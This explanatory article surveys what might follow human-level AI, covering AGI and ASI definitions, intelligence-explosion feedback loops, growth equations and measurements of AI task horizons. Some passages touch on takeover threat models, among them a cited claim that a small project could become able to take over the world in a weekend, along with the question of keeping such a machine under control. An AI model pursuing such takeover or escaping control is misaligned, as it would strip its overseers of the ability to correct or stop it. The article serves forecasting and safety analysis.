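# What happens after human-level AI: the competing scenarios

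## What does "after human-level AI" mean, and what do the scenarios disagree about?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system about as capable as a median person on most cognitive tasks. Many of the largest AI organisations now aim to build one within a decade, and researchers in computer science, economics and philosophy have begun to ask what would come afterwards. Some expect an "intelligence explosion", a rapid and self-reinforcing rise in capability in which AI does the research that improves AI and pulls far ahead of people. Others expect the larger gains to come from societies of AI systems and humans working together. Others picture AI as a cheap metered service, like electricity. And some think that firms, laws and professions will determine how fast things change, however capable AI becomes.

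### Human-level and superhuman

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, defines both ends of the period. It uses AGI to mean the median-human machine just described. An artificial superintelligence (ASI) has to beat a well-coordinated group of tens of thousands of experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and finish in about a tenth of the time or less. It has to do this on virtually every task. Such a group is roughly equivalent to an entire research field, or a large corporation, working on nothing else. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins at a superhuman level, does not qualify because it is superhuman in only one domain.

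The imagined experts have only the technology and textbooks of 2010. Without some such limit, the standard would keep rising, since better tools make people more capable. People with a free choice of tools could even build an ASI and give it the problem. Genewein and colleagues also considered a harder test, under which a system counts as ASI once a large group of humans can add nothing to its performance. They rejected it, partly because it could wrongly suggest that people would then be obsolete. Somebody would still have to direct the system towards results that people find worthwhile.

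Both terms are based on a formal measure, the Legg–Hutter score, which is an agent's average performance over all computable tasks, with simpler tasks weighted more heavily. The highest possible score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer can run. Intelligence is a continuum on this measure, so the exact position of the AGI and ASI thresholds matters less than the distance between them, which is large. A system as good as a human expert in every field would be past AGI but still well short of ASI. Much of the disagreement about what happens after human-level AI is over how long AI would remain between the two.

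The economist Tom Cunningham, in *Taking AGI Literally*, sets a far stricter test for AGI: there must be nothing a person can do that it can't, however obscure the skill, and it must handle manual jobs too, by controlling a robot. This lets him treat AI as extra labour, interchangeable with people. He supposes 100 million human-equivalent AGIs at the start, doubling in number every year, and finds that standard economic models then produce growth unprecedented in human history.

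Economists who expect modest growth often point to bottlenecks, which are tasks that can't be sped up along with the rest and so hold back the whole economy. Cunningham replies that anyone who still sees such a bottleneck is describing a world before AGI. That is true under his definition but not under DeepMind's, which a machine could meet by matching the median person at most cognitive tasks, even if no robot could repair a boiler. So a forecaster who predicts a small boost from AGI and one who predicts an economic upheaval may agree about every machine and disagree only about which one counts as AGI.

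Cunningham is unsure how much of the disagreement comes from differing definitions of AGI, and some of it probably doesn't. He cites a Forecasting Research Institute survey in which experts considered a "rapid" scenario for 2030, with AI ahead of people in most cognitive and physical tasks. They expected it to bring only about 1.5% of extra GDP growth over 2025–2050, relative to slow progress. Cunningham considers that scenario pretty close to his own definition of AGI and finds the forecast hard to understand. But the scenario leaves out some tasks that his definition includes, and any bottleneck would be in those tasks, so the definition may explain part of the gap even here.

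### Why no single day marks the threshold

Machine ability is uneven, which researchers call "jagged". A model can be far above every human at one task and below an ordinary adult at the next. AGI requires breadth, so it arrives only when the weaker abilities catch up, and by then the stronger ones will have been superhuman for some time. Genewein and colleagues therefore expect the first AGI to exceed people at many tasks from the start. The date given for AGI will also depend on which tasks an observer counts and how many of them make up "most".

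The unevenness comes partly from how much information machines and people can take in and share. Today's language models can read several books in seconds and have memorised large parts of the internet, so they have an enormous advantage on tasks that reward broad reading. Genewein and colleagues report an argument by N. Lawrence that because humans can convey so little information through speech, they have to form deep internal models of the world and of one another, and layers of abstraction that let them communicate. A machine that can communicate far more information may never need such models and may not develop them. Training on human writing clearly transfers some human abstractions, but whether it transfers enough is an open question.

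The best systems of late 2026 are an extreme case of this pattern. They have proved that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluids under an outside force, can blow up in finite time. They have also proposed a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about quantum speed-ups, written in Lean, a formal language and proof checker. AI ported the 500,000-line codebase of Bun, a programming tool, from one language to another in under two weeks. It also found, confirmed and drafted patches for nearly a thousand flaws in the Linux kernel that let a local user gain extra privileges. A median person could do none of this, but Genewein and colleagues, who collect these cases, still place current models short of AGI because they are not yet general enough. Many of these results also took very expensive runs, so ordinary users can't afford everything the best systems can do.

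### What digital minds have that people lack

All the accounts start from a few facts about software. The most important is that an engineer can copy an AI system exactly, including what it has learned, whereas a human expert takes decades to train and that training is lost when the expert dies. Once one instance has become a good tax lawyer, a thousand can start work the same afternoon, and their operator can pause or delete them when demand falls. The operator can also move the system to a newer or more efficient computer.

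More hardware can also make a system run faster or let it pursue many lines of thought at once, and its working memory can grow far beyond the human range. Instances can pool their experience by storing and replaying one another's records, and copies of the same model can merge what they learn directly by averaging the numerical adjustments that training makes to each of them. But a record of another agent's decisions does not always contain what an agent needs to learn to decide well itself. Digital machines may also use more energy than analogue ones, including brains, would need for the same work.

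The number of such minds grows with hardware. Genewein and colleagues put the yearly growth at about 1.5-fold for computing power per dollar, 2.5-fold for spending on AI hardware, and 3-fold for algorithmic efficiency. Multiplying these gives 11.25, which they round down to a tenfold yearly rise in effective compute, the product of computing power and algorithmic efficiency. At that rate, effective compute would grow ten-billion-fold in ten years. For each AI instance that can run today, ten billion could run then, which is more than the number of people alive.

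Genewein and colleagues call the tenfold rate conservative because it lies at the lower end of published estimates. The population estimate also assumes that investment keeps compounding for a decade, that better models don't each need much more computing power, and that companies use the capacity to run copies rather than for research or simulations. Any of these assumptions could be wrong. But even if the estimate is a thousand times too high, there would still be millions of AI workers for each one running now. Genewein and colleagues also think AI is unlikely to level off near human intelligence, at least if one counts collectives of AI systems.

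### The three dividing questions

The accounts part company over how fast capability grows, whether it sits in one system or many, and how quickly institutions take it up.

Growth in effective compute does not determine how fast AI progresses, because nobody knows how much ability increases with compute. If each equal step in ability takes ten times as much compute as the last, a tenfold yearly rise in compute produces steady, unspectacular progress. If ability rises in proportion to compute, it grows exponentially, and AI that speeds up its own improvement could make it grow even faster.

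It can be hard to say whether one system or many holds the capability, because a million copies of one model could count as either. Genewein and colleagues allow a single ASI to consist of millions of instances. In practice, the issue is how alike the copies are and who controls them. A million identical instances controlled by one company pose a different problem from a million varied ones that have thousands of owners and trade and argue with each other.

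Take-up, or institutional absorption, is the process by which firms, laws, professions and governments change so that people can use a technology fully. It can lag far behind invention. For example, a hospital may have an accurate diagnostic system for years before it settles who is responsible for signing the system's reports.

In the intelligence-explosion account, capability climbs within years or less, and the lead tends to concentrate because self-improvement would widen the gap between the front-runner and a rival a few months behind. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* discusses this danger. Institutions also fall behind in this account, and Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that there would be no time for extended deliberation or slow trial and error.

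In the distributed-intelligence account, the decisive gains come from networks of people and AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision), so capability grows only as fast as the members can learn to coordinate. On this view, institutions are part of the network, and their quality helps determine how intelligent it becomes.

The utility account does not require another large advance in the most capable AI systems, because the falling price of existing abilities is enough to make cognitive work a commodity. Many interchangeable suppliers sell it, and as the price drops, more firms buy it much as they buy electricity. Eric Drexler's picture of AI as a collection of services is a forerunner of this account.

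The last account treats AI as what Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call a "normal technology". On this view, its effects will be profound but no larger than the internet's, and they will arrive slowly enough for societies to adapt. The account is compatible with rapid progress in the laboratory and with one supplier or many, because what happens outside the laboratory depends on institutions, which adjust slowly.

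### Where the arguments began

The statistician I. J. Good described much of this in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). He imagined engineers building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then one with that of a baby, and then, for slightly more money, one with that of a baby Newton. They would educate this last machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. He expected science to advance faster than ever before at that point, which he guessed would come in 1978.

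Good also considered whether there would be one machine or many. He wrote that machines could communicate far faster than a human committee, and that with tight enough links it would be "a matter of definition" whether there was one machine or several. He also described a future without an explosion, in which machines hit a ceiling and excel only at retrieving information, translating, and quickly producing uninspired music and poetry. Those machines would still transform research and trade. He thought such a ceiling was unlikely, but this future is close to today's utility account.

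Three years later, Good (1965) gave the famous version of the argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at all intellectual activities. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines, and an intelligence explosion would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

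Good's machine falls between AGI and ASI, since he compared it with the cleverest individual and never with a large group. His reasoning depends on one skill, designing AI systems. The median person cannot do this, so matching the median person would not by itself set off the intelligence explosion. But a system could become an outstanding AI researcher while still failing at things most adults manage, so if Good's argument works at all, the explosion might begin before AGI arrives.

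Vernor Vinge's *Technological Singularity* (1993) used "singularity" for the moment when greater-than-human intelligence appears and older ways of predicting the future stop working. Vinge said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030, a window that is still open. He described four ways it could happen. An AI project could succeed, large computer networks could "wake up" together with their users, people could merge closely with their computers, or biology could improve the human brain. He thought amplifying human intelligence would probably be easier than building a mind from scratch, so he anticipated the distributed account as much as the explosion account.

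Vinge also distinguished "weak" superhumanity, a human-like mind running very fast, from a "strong" kind that differs in quality. He asked whether a thousand years of thought by a speeded-up dog would add up to any human insight. Copying and speed, two of the advantages listed above, produce the weak kind almost automatically, but that doesn't settle whether enough of it would ever amount to the strong kind. Without superhuman minds, Vinge expected only a glut of technical riches that society would never properly absorb.

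Speed became the main point of disagreement in 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated it in a long series of blog posts, later collected as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Yudkowsky's case rested on what he called the protected level, the process that produces improvements but is itself left largely unchanged. Evolution produced ever more complex animals while natural selection stayed nearly the same, and people built science and industry with brains they could not redesign. An AI that could rewrite its own source code would improve its own ability to make improvements, so he saw no reason for its progress to be limited to past growth rates. In *Foom Debate, Again*, Hanson later summarised the claim as saying that a cheap and unnoticed project could become able to take over the world in perhaps a weekend.

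Hanson answered from economic history. He argued that humanity's overall growth rate had jumped and stayed high only three times, with the arrival of humans, farming and industry, while dozens of other new factors had produced no such jump. The gains had also spread more equally each time, which he attributed to information leaking more easily to competitors. His best case study was Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 the team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, but it then lost most of its funding and dispersed without having displaced anyone. Hanson concluded that useful tools need thousands of small insights from a large community, which a single team cannot supply, however far ahead it starts.

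Events since then have supported Hanson's view of how AI would reach its present level. It took huge investment, and Genewein and colleagues attribute most of the gains in algorithmic efficiency to many small changes that add up, with few breakthroughs as large as the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Yudkowsky's claim, however, was about what happens once AI can improve itself, which Engelbart's tools never came close to doing.

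The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the dispute its standard vocabulary in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 6*, part of an online reading group's notes on the book, explains that the passage from human-level AI to superintelligence could be a slow takeoff lasting decades or centuries, a moderate one lasting months or years, or a fast one lasting minutes to days. The speed determines who has time to respond. Bostrom compared the effort going into a system with the difficulty of improving it, and called the point where most of the effort comes from the system itself the "crossover". He thought effort would rise after human level while difficulty stayed the same or fell, and he judged a fast or moderate takeoff likely without ruling out a slow one.

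One objection in the reading group's notes uses Google to show how weak such feedback can be. If Google made its search 10% faster, and its staff spent 0.5% of their working time searching, the company would save 0.05% of that time, and its next improvement would come only about 1.0005 times as fast. Crossover needs a system that supplies most of its own inputs, which is much harder than being useful to its makers. Another objection concerns Bostrom's suggestion that a new human-level AI might leap ahead by reading the whole internet. A participant asked why it would not have done that before reaching human level. This objection has held up, because today's models absorbed much of the internet while still well short of AGI, and Genewein and colleagues report that data on that scale is nearly exhausted. A sudden takeoff would need some other source of improvement, and the main remaining candidate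 is AI's own contribution to AI research.

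## How would an intelligence explosion work?

An intelligence explosion would come from a feedback loop in which AI does research on AI, the research yields AI that is better or cheaper to run, and the improved AI does the next round of research. Whether this loop would leave human intelligence far behind, as Good expected, depends on how much each round adds to the next and how long each round takes.

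Suppose a company has a system that can do the whole job of an AI researcher, and enough chips to run 10,000 copies of it. The copies suggest changes to how the company trains its models, write the code, test the changes in small experiments and keep the ones that help. Some changes make the next model more capable. Others let it do the same work with half the computing power, so the same chips can run 20,000 copies, which then start on the next round of improvements.

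This loop is usually called recursive self-improvement, and an explosion is only one of its possible outcomes. The philosopher Toby Ord, who works out its mathematics in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), uses the term even when people still do almost all of the work, and even when the gains soon fizzle out.

The loop could also run for some time before anyone noticed much difference. Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought estimate that the world's research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while AI's total cognitive labour grows more than 500 times as fast as that of humans. If AI supplied 1% as much research labour as humans do and its contribution grew tenfold a year, total research effort would rise by about 9% in the first year, which would be easy to miss. By the end of the second year AI would match the human contribution, and during the third year total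 effort would rise more than fivefold.

### Software, chip design and chip production

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and Will MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes three feedback loops, in which AI could improve the software it runs on, improve the design of chips, or increase the number of chips that factories produce.

The software loop is the fastest because it needs no new hardware. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argue that AI might become dramatically more capable on existing chips, through better network architectures, training methods and data. They are responding to sceptics, who often ask whether AI could build better chips quickly enough to drive an explosion. Software already improves quickly. Algorithmic efficiency roughly triples each year, and MacAskill and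 Moorhouse cite an informal estimate by the AI company Anthropic that refinements made after the main training run, such as better prompting and teaching models to use tools, add another factor of three each year.

Even within software, some rounds of improvement take much longer than others. An AI system can rewrite its scaffold (the ordinary program that gives a model its instructions and tools) in seconds. A better method of pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data, takes months to yield a better model. Ord expects the very short loops to stop producing gains early. An agent that keeps redesigning its scaffold may find some improvements, but the model inside stays the same.

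In the chip-design loop, AI works out how to get more computation from each chip, then a factory has to make the new chips and a data centre has to install them. A design that suits existing factories could complete the loop in months or a few years. Ord estimates that the loop would take decades if it required a new manufacturing method, such as a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique that prints the smallest circuits with light.

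In the chip-production loop, AI and eventually robots would help build more factories, which would make more chips, which would run more AI. Each cycle would take years at today's speeds because it requires building plants and power supplies. There is no sharp line between this loop and the wider industrial explosion that some economists and futurists expect.

The loops can run together. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill call the result a software intelligence explosion if only the first loop drives it, an AI-technology explosion if chip design also contributes, and a full-stack explosion if all three run. If software progress stalled, the slower loops could still accelerate AI development, gradually at first and very quickly later. The type of explosion also affects how concentrated power becomes, because a single company could keep a software explosion inside its own data centres, whereas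 a full-stack explosion would need factories, suppliers and energy from many countries.

### The growth equation

Recent attempts to model the loop mostly start from one equation:

dA/dt = k × A^r

A is the capability of AI on some numerical scale and t is time, so dA/dt is the rate at which capability rises. The constant k sets the overall pace. The exponent r measures how strongly the rate depends on current capability. If r is 0, there is no feedback, and A rises by the same amount every year. If r is 1, doubling A doubles the rate, and A grows exponentially, as with compound interest. If r is above 1, doubling A more than doubles the rate.

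Take A = 1 at the start and k = 1 per year. Capability then rises as follows:

| Years elapsed | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 2 | 5.4 | 7.4 | 21 |
| 3 | 10 | 20 | 2,150 |
| 3.3 | 13 | 27 | 4.6 million |

After one year, an observer with rough measurements could hardly tell the three cases apart. After three years, the third case is more than a hundred times ahead of the exponential. At exactly 10/3 years (about 3.3), it reaches a vertical asymptote, meaning that A passes every finite number before then. Mathematicians call this a singularity. Growth that follows this equation with r above 1 is called hyperbolic.

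This is because, in this equation, each doubling takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. With r = 1, every doubling takes 8.3 months. With r = 0.8, the first takes 8.9 months and each later one takes about 15% longer than the last, so growth continues but keeps slowing. With r = 1.3, the first takes 7.5 months and each later one takes only 81% as long as the last. The tenth takes about five weeks, and infinitely many doublings would take a finite time.

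Hyperbolic growth has a historical precedent. As Ord recounts, the economist Michael Kremer found in 1993 that over the last million years the growth rate of the human population was roughly proportional to its size, which corresponds to r = 2. Larger populations produced more ideas, which made it possible to feed more people. But population growth has slowed since the 1960s, long before any asymptote.

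Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects AI capability to become infinite. The usual claim is that a hyperbola might describe part of the growth better than an exponential, before some limit bends the curve into an S shape. That part might last only a few years and still cover an enormous range of capability. Genewein and colleagues also expect friction to slow growth well before a singularity, but they consider it unknown at what point this would happen.

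### Why r might be above or below 1

The most common way to estimate r borrows a model of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. He built it to explain why growth stays steady while the number of researchers keeps rising. Its main equation is:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant for how productive each researcher is.

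The exponent λ (lambda) is 1 or less and accounts for duplicated effort. Teams often unknowingly try the same thing, and large groups spend time coordinating, so twice as many researchers produce less than twice as much progress. If λ is 0.6, doubling the researchers multiplies progress by about 1.5.

The exponent β (beta) is above 0 and accounts for ideas getting harder to find, since researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first. If the number of researchers is fixed, each doubling of A cuts its percentage growth rate by 19% if β is 0.3 and by 43% if β is 0.8. A fixed number of researchers therefore could not sustain even exponential growth. Jones argued that growth was steady in the past because the number of researchers kept rising.

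Now let AI do the research. The amount of AI labour is the computing power available, C, multiplied by how efficiently the software uses it, and that efficiency is the very thing the researchers are improving. So L = C × A, and putting this into Jones's equation gives:

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

If C stays fixed, δ × C^λ is a constant and can replace k. The equation is then the one in the previous section, with r = 1 + λ − β, so the loop explodes when λ is larger than β. Each doubling of efficiency doubles the workforce, which speeds up research by an amount that depends on λ, but it also uses up easy ideas, which slows research by an amount that depends on β. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.3, the speedup is larger than the slowdown and r is 1.3. If β is 0.8 instead, r is 0.8 and the loop does not explode.

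Jones's model also suggests a way to estimate r from past data. When the number of human researchers grows at a steady percentage rate, technology in the model eventually grows λ/β times as fast. If algorithms have improved faster than their research inputs grew, λ must be larger than β. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes this as the conventional inference. For example, if inputs grew by 20% a year and algorithms improved by 40% a year, λ would be nearly twice β, and the same research would explode if fully automated.

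This inference assumes that a million AI copies would duplicate one another's work to the same degree as a growing human profession. It also assumes that labour is the only input to research, though AI research uses a great deal of computing power for experiments. If either assumption is wrong, the estimate of r could be above 1 when the true value is below it, or the reverse.

The letter r has a second meaning in this literature, which causes some confusion. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) uses it for the "returns to R&D". If doubling the number of researchers doubles software efficiency, the returns are 1, and if it quadruples efficiency, they are 2. In Jones's terms this is λ/β. The returns and the exponent in the growth equation pass 1 at the same point, so either can be used to tell whether there is an explosion, but otherwise their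 values differ. The case with λ at 0.6 and β at 0.3 has returns of 2 and an exponent of 1.3. Using 2 as the exponent by mistake would put the asymptote one year away instead of 3.3.

### A loop that runs through the whole economy

The loop described so far contains only software, with AI doing all of the research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a whole economy in which AI does some fraction of the tasks in each sector. Progress in one sector helps research in others. Better algorithms give chip designers more AI labour, and the chips they design give algorithm researchers more computing power. Higher output also creates a financial loop, because the economy can then spend more on research and on running AI.

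Growth explodes in this model if the technological and financial loops together outweigh diminishing returns. As Davidson, Halperin and colleagues put it in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, each dollar spent on running AI must eventually produce more than a dollar of output. Checking whether it does requires three inputs: the labour share (the part of national income that people receive for work), the strength of diminishing returns in technologies such as algorithms and hardware, and the fraction of tasks that AI has taken over in each sector. The paper takes its estimates of diminishing returns from earlier studies of how much research effort further progress requires.

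If AI automates the same fraction of tasks everywhere, only 13% is enough for explosive growth. Automating 8% would double the economy's long-run growth rate.

A modest strengthening of a loop that is already fairly strong can change the outcome completely, which is why 8% only doubles growth while five points more removes every limit. In a simplified version of the loop, a gain of 1% leads, by way of the other sectors, to a further gain of half a percent, which leads to a quarter, and so on. The total is 2%, twice the original gain. If each gain instead leads to another nine-tenths as large, the total is ten times the original. Once each gain leads to another at least as large, the total has no limit.

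The effect of automation also depends on the sector. Returns to research have historically diminished much less in hardware than in other sectors, so automating a task in hardware research does about ten times as much to bring on explosive growth as automating a task in the production of final goods. In a simulation that Davidson and colleagues fitted to recent AI trends, automating all software research but only 5% of the tasks in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years.

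Davidson and colleagues obtain the 13% figure with a Cobb–Douglas production function, a standard formula in which 1% more machine work raises output by the same percentage however much machine work there already is. In this formula, tasks that only people can do never hold up the rest. If they do in practice, each extra batch of AI workers adds less than the one before, and the growth that AI brings gradually declines. The economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti study this effect, which *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* calls "endogenous dampening".

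Davidson and colleagues consider such bottlenecks important, and they show that explosive growth can survive them if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. This condition is much more demanding than the original one, because the fraction of tasks done by AI has to keep rising quickly past 13% as the remaining human tasks become more of an obstacle. Even without bottlenecks, an economy just past the threshold might take many decades to diverge, and could look fairly ordinary for much of that time. The six-year simulation is faster because its feedback loop is far stronger, but it leaves out the bottlenecks.

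### Growth without an asymptote

All these models treat growth faster than exponential as growth towards an asymptote. In the equation dA/dt = kA^r the two do always go together, but Ord shows that this is a peculiarity of using a power of A. He considers instead:

dA/dt = A × log(A)

The logarithm rises without limit, though very slowly, so A grows by a larger and larger percentage and eventually overtakes every exponential. Starting from A = 2, with time in years, it reaches about 6.6 after one year, 168 after two, 1.1 million after three and 27 million billion after four. A is still finite at every date, so it has no vertical asymptote.

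An equation has an asymptote if A reaches infinity in a finite time. To calculate that time, we can divide A's growth into tiny steps, divide the size of each step by the speed at that point, and add up the results. With a speed of A^1.3, the total is 3.3 years, as in the worked example. With a speed of A × log(A), the total is infinite, so there is no asymptote.

An equation like this could arise if A were the number of AI researchers and each became slightly more productive as the population grew, because each could draw on the others' work. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who popularised the word "singularity", preferred this form because he found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. Ord admits that the range of equations between exponential growth and an asymptote is narrow, and that a little duplicated effort or a shortage of easy ideas could push the process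 out of that range. He thinks the case matters mainly because the equations leave out the time that each turn of the loop takes.

### How long each turn takes

A new model has to finish training before it can help build the next one, but the equations treat improvement as continuous, as if each small gain fed straight back into research. Ord calls the time for one turn of the loop its generation time, a term he borrows from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions.

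If every turn takes the same time, there can be no asymptote. Suppose a company releases a new model every six months, each with the square of its predecessor's capability, starting from 10. Capability rises to 100, then 10,000, then 100 million, and after five years it is a number with 1,025 digits. This growth is absurdly fast, but capability is still finite because it has come from only ten finite improvements. The same holds if turns become shorter but never fall below some minimum length, even one second.

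An asymptote requires the time per turn to shrink towards zero quickly enough. If the first turn takes six months, the second three, the third one and a half, and so on, infinitely many turns fit into one year. The size of each improvement hardly matters, since adding 1 to A on every turn would be enough to make A grow without limit within the year.

The turns also have to shrink fast enough. If the first takes six months, the second three, the third two, and the hundredth a hundredth of six months, their total length still grows without limit, though slowly. A thousand turns would take nearly four years. Ord's general result is that an asymptote appears if, and only if, the turns add up to a finite time while the improvements add up to an infinite amount.

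In 1985, Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of AI theory, gave an early example of how AI could improve computers in ever-shorter cycles. Engineers had been doubling the speed of computers about every two years. Solomonoff reasoned that once AIs did this work, each doubling would also make the AIs work twice as fast. If the first doubling took two years, the second would take one year and the third six months, leading to a singularity four years after the start.

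The trouble is that the turns soon become very short. In the series that begins with six months, the tenth turn lasts about nine hours and the twentieth about 30 seconds, in which the AI would have to find an improvement, test it and put it to use. Some shortening is plausible. Eth and Davidson point out that better algorithms have historically made training runs and experiments more efficient, so later gains could make them progressively faster. But Ord expects every kind of loop to reach a minimum time that no amount of intelligence can remove. This is a persuasive objection to a literal singularity but a weaker one to a dangerous acceleration, because cutting a turn from six months to a week would already change the situation enormously.

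Ord describes several phases an explosion might go through. AI first improves exponentially at the pace set by human researchers. As AI takes over their work, each turn of the improvement cycle gets shorter and growth becomes faster than exponential. When the turns can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again at a much faster rate, provided that each turn still multiplies capability by about the same factor, which Ord considers quite plausible. Finally, growth levels off as capability approaches some ceiling. The hyperbolic equation could fit the second phase well and still give badly wrong predictions for the later phases.

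Rising growth rates are therefore not enough to show that a singularity is coming. If capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and the rate kept rising by ten percentage points a month for ever, there would never be a singularity, although the older models would suggest one was coming. The doubling time is also a poor guide, because it can fall towards zero even if each generation takes the same time, provided the improvements keep getting larger. Ord suggests that governments might require the leading companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for the later stage in which models learn from problems with checkable answers.

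Even good data couldn't settle whether an asymptote exists, because that depends on how the loop behaves at higher levels of capability, which nobody can measure yet. Weak returns now could become strong later, or the reverse. Ord therefore treats an exponent above 1 in today's data as some evidence for an explosion but far from proof. He also warns that AI research could become dangerously fast without any change in the shape of the curve. If AI made everything happen ten times as fast, a decade of progress would take a year.

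### More researchers or smarter ones

In the model based on Jones's equation, A is the efficiency of the software. When A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, but each is only as clever as before. The model therefore describes what Vinge called weak superhumanity, and Ord calls the result a labour explosion. He notes that nobody has yet properly modelled an explosion in intelligence itself.

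He regards such models as something of a lower bound, because AI researchers could always work on making their successors smarter, and presumably would whenever that was more useful than making them cheaper. That is reasonable as a claim about speed, but even a very large labour explosion wouldn't necessarily produce a mind superior to people in every respect. Much recent progress has come from training on tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming. Ord points out that in fields with no clean way to score an answer, performance might level off even with unlimited computing power.

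Modelling intelligence directly is difficult because it has no agreed scale. Chess programs improve roughly linearly when measured by Elo ratings, the standard ranking for players. But Elo ratings are logarithmic, so the same programs improve exponentially when measured by their odds of beating a fixed opponent. Whether progress counts as faster than exponential can therefore depend on the choice of units. An asymptote is less sensitive to that choice, since a quantity and its logarithm go to infinity at the same time.

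Some measures can reach infinity without anything remarkable happening. Ord's example is the average time a system works before it makes a mistake, which becomes infinite when the system's accuracy on that kind of task reaches 100%. He thinks the same caution applies to the time horizon, a popular measure from the evaluation group METR based on the length of the tasks that AI can complete. A system with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable on the sort of computer work in METR's tests, but it might still learn slowly or lack originality.

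Davidson and Tom Houlden avoid the problem of units by measuring an explosion in years of ordinary progress. In Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), they estimate about a 60% chance that a software explosion would fit more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would fit in more than ten. They define a year of progress by the recent overall rate, which came from both more computing power and better software, so the explosion would have to match both with software alone. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, three years of progress is a thousandfold increase and six years is a millionfold increase.

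Davidson and Houlden use an estimate by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt to show what a factor of a million might mean. A company might begin with 30,000 AI systems at the level of top human experts, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. It might end with 30 million, each thinking 120 times as fast. The gap in ability between each of these systems and a top expert would be about three times the gap between a top expert and an ordinary one. The extra copies and speed multiply the amount of thinking by 4,000. If they use computing power in proportion, a factor of 250 is left over to make each system smarter. The growth equations don't predict how much smarter the systems would become, so that part of the estimate rests on Greenblatt's judgement.

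## Is AI research already speeding itself up, and what could stop it?

AI is probably already speeding up AI research at Anthropic, a leading AI company. Its models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before, and outside evaluators guess that AI accounts for most of the current speed-up. It is much less clear whether better AI will keep speeding up the research that improves it. Most of the other evidence concerns individual tasks, which AI can make much faster without making research as a whole much faster.

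### How long a task AI can complete

The best-known measure is METR's time horizon. METR times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has AI models attempt the same tasks. A model's horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. A model with a ten-hour horizon may take only minutes on a task that takes people ten hours, and it will fail about half the tasks of that length.

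Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons now double about every 3.6 months. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. If that pace continued, the horizon would pass a working year of 2,000 hours in a little under two years.

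The trend is more reliable than the horizons. METR treats the human time for each task as exact, although some times come from only a few attempts and others are estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler, allowed for this and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. The analyst could not rule out one bias that would affect the trend. If METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest people, they would have finished sooner than typical experts, and those tasks would look shorter than they are.

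Multiplying task length by the same factor also doesn't always add the same difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks and found that difficulty hardly rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. This can't explain the recent gains of today's best models, which are well past 30-minute tasks, but it makes the early part of the time-horizon graph a poor guide to how fast ability was growing.

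The larger omission is judgement. METR also tried models on research tasks that have no automatic score, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did.

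Ordinary research work is also messier than a test. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR-style horizons with data from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs inside those companies. He required an 80% success rate and estimated each model's METR horizon from its score on a general capability index. The estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. His method adds a layer of extrapolation that METR's own measurements don't have, but that is unlikely to account for gaps this large. They suggest that a model with a one-day horizon on METR's tasks can do much less than a day of a researcher's ordinary work.

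### Choosing the right experiment

Research involves writing code, but also deciding which experiments to run and what the results mean, a skill that researchers call taste. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared 20 models with 24 human experts, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Nvidia.

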